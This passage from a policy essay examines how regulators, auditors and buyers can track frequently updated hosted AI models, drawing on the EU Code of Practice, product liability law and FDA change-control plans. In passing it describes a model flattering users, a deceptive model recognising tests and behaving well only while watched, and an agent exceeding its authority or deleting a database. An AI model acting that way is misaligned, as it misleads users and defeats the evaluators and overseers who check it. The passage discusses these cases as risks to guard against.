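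On this reading, GPT-4o was one model before and after it began flattering people. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights, are also one model. OpenAI planned to keep the same base for later versions of GPT-6, so several of those might be one model despite their different names and behavior. This reading is useful to a regulator because a developer can't escape its duties by renaming a product, but it is far too broad for a buyer trying to build up a track record, since it groups together versions that behave differently.

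According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold would be 10²⁵ operations. But compute is a poor guide to changes in disposition, since a new system prompt can change a model's disposition without any training.

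The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, deals more directly with changes to a model. Each signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and must update the report if a change materially undermines that explanation. One example is a material change in the model's "propensities", roughly its dispositions, as a result of further training, new tools or more computation per answer.

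When a developer makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Each update includes a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the report changed. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with exceptions such as models that haven't changed or that they will surpass within a month.

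Of these rules, the Code comes closest to tying a test to the system on sale. But a developer that expects a change to be subtle, as OpenAI did with the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, may see no reason for a new assessment. An accidental change, like those caused by Anthropic's server faults in 2025, requires an updated assessment only once the developer knows about it. Ordinary flattery may also fall outside the Code, which covers only systemic risks.

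Buyers see little of what the AI Office receives. Under the Code, developers publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes an exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer". Developers must name the model involved when they report a serious incident. They must also keep detailed documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on sale, so a record will outlast the model, but customers won't be able to read most of it.

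### Yearly audits and liability for updates

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A vendor that releases a version every ten weeks will release about five a year. If an auditor examined the newest version on a random day, another would replace it after five weeks on average, about a tenth of the time until the next audit. An audit of the company's procedures could stay relevant for longer, but it would reveal less about how any one version behaves. Procedures also change. For example, Anthropic revised its scaling policy four times between February and July 2026.

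The EU's new Product Liability Directive relies on lawsuits instead of inspections. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, including software that runs on the provider's computers. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. The directive removes this defence if the product is still under the manufacturer's control and the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period after which claims normally expire.

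This suits hosted models, which remain under the vendor's control. It may also give vendors a reason to keep a precise log of their changes, even if no customer asks for one. Someone who sues over harm from a chatbot has to show that the product was defective, and may need to know which configuration produced the response. Only the vendor is likely to have that information. A court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence and, if the vendor fails to do so, presume that the product was defective.

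Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. A firm whose coding agent deletes its database would have to rely on its contract or other laws.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI. Manufacturers want to improve the software after the FDA has cleared a device, but a significant change normally needs another review. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new review, as long as it follows the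 plan.

An AI vendor could write a similar plan for a hosted model. The plan might let the vendor change hardware and serving software freely as long as the model's rate of flattery stayed within two percentage points of the reviewed version's. For a model that flattered users in 10% of test conversations, the vendor would need about 1,700 scored answers from each configuration to rule out a larger shift with 95% confidence, even if the measured rates were identical.

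The vendor would have to compare each new configuration with the one the regulator reviewed. If it compared each update only with the previous one, ten updates could raise the rate from 10% to nearly 30% without any of them breaking the rule.

Such a plan could supply the definition of "substantially modified" that SB 53 leaves to developers. Developers already have to describe how they decide, but no regulator has to approve their criteria the way the FDA approves a device maker's plan. General-purpose models are also harder to plan for than medical devices. The maker of a device that only looks for strokes in brain scans can test it on scans with known answers. A chatbot has so many uses that an update could pass every test in the plan and still make the model worse at something nobody thought to test.

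### The case for changing models quickly

A version that never changes also keeps its faults, and it can become more dangerous as people find and share ways around its safeguards. Suppose a rule had required OpenAI to give 30 days' notice before correcting GPT-4o in April 2025. At the earlier illustrative rate of 50,000 bad conversations a week, about 214,000 would have taken place during the notice period, compared with 29,000 in the four days the correction actually took.

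O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) argue in *Deployment corrections* that developers must be able to act fast after release, because earlier tests will miss some dangers. Testing methods are immature, and a general-purpose model has too many uses to test them all. Some problems arise only when a model meets other systems or determined attackers, and some harms take time to develop. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over. They recommend that developers prepare a range of responses, including blocking certain users, limiting requests, filtering answers, banning risky uses and shutting the model down. These responses only work if the developer controls access to the model.

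In one of their imagined cases, a company whose model has long been used safely lets customers send it more requests per hour. The higher limit makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and someone uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit, except for approved customers such as emergency services, and publicly announces the change. The model's weights and prompt could have stayed the same throughout, yet its safe record under the old limit was a poor guide to what would happen under the higher one.

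But O'Brien and colleagues warn that frequent small updates can be risky if developers don't test them first. Quick changes are safest when a vendor returns to a configuration it knows, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A new fix can introduce faults, as Anthropic found when it removed an old workaround in August 2025.

A rule could let vendors fix an urgent fault at once but require them to log the change within a few days. The log could leave out details that would help attackers until everyone had the fix. The Code already gives developers some flexibility. A fix that only reduces a model's risks shouldn't weaken the case that the model is safe, so the developer could probably release it without waiting for a full assessment. The AI Office may also accept a short interim report from a developer acting in good faith, followed by the full report up to 15 business days later.

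### Testing each release

If versions don't last long enough to earn a record, buyers could rely on evaluators who test every release. The Code partly requires this. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers must use independent outside evaluators unless a model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or they can't find anyone qualified. The Code, as drafted by Samwald and colleagues, also requires developers to give the AI Office any available reports from these evaluators, but lets the evaluators control publication of their findings.

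Tests work well for faults that are common or easy to provoke. Evaluators can send a model a few thousand harmless questions and measure how often it refuses to answer. They can also provoke rarer faults, such as an agent exceeding its authority. For such faults, a good test before release is better than a long record because buyers can have the results on the first day.

Tests are a weaker substitute when a fault takes time to do harm. If a model's flattery makes someone overconfident over six months, a six-month test would usually end after the vendor had replaced the version being tested. A model that deceives customers may deceive evaluators just as easily. Testing before release also can't find faults that arise later, such as those in Anthropic's servers or in Claude Code. Evaluators may also miss a fault they have no test for, as OpenAI did with flattery in April 2025.

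Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, could fill some of these gaps. With enough access, they could follow training, read complaints, see each configuration change and check that the company was serving the system they had tested. They could have learned about Fable 5's hidden safeguard without triggering it. But they would depend on the company for access and might come to share its outlook. Confidentiality agreements could also prevent them from telling buyers what they had seen.

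Buyers would then need to know which evaluators to trust, and an evaluator can build a track record even when models can't. If an evaluator tested 60 releases from several vendors over three years and missed no serious faults, buyers could be 95% confident that it missed such faults in fewer than one release in 20. But if vendors chose and paid the evaluators, lenient ones might get more work. An evaluator's record would also include only the misses that somebody later discovered, so it could have a perfect record on deception because nobody else had noticed the deception either.
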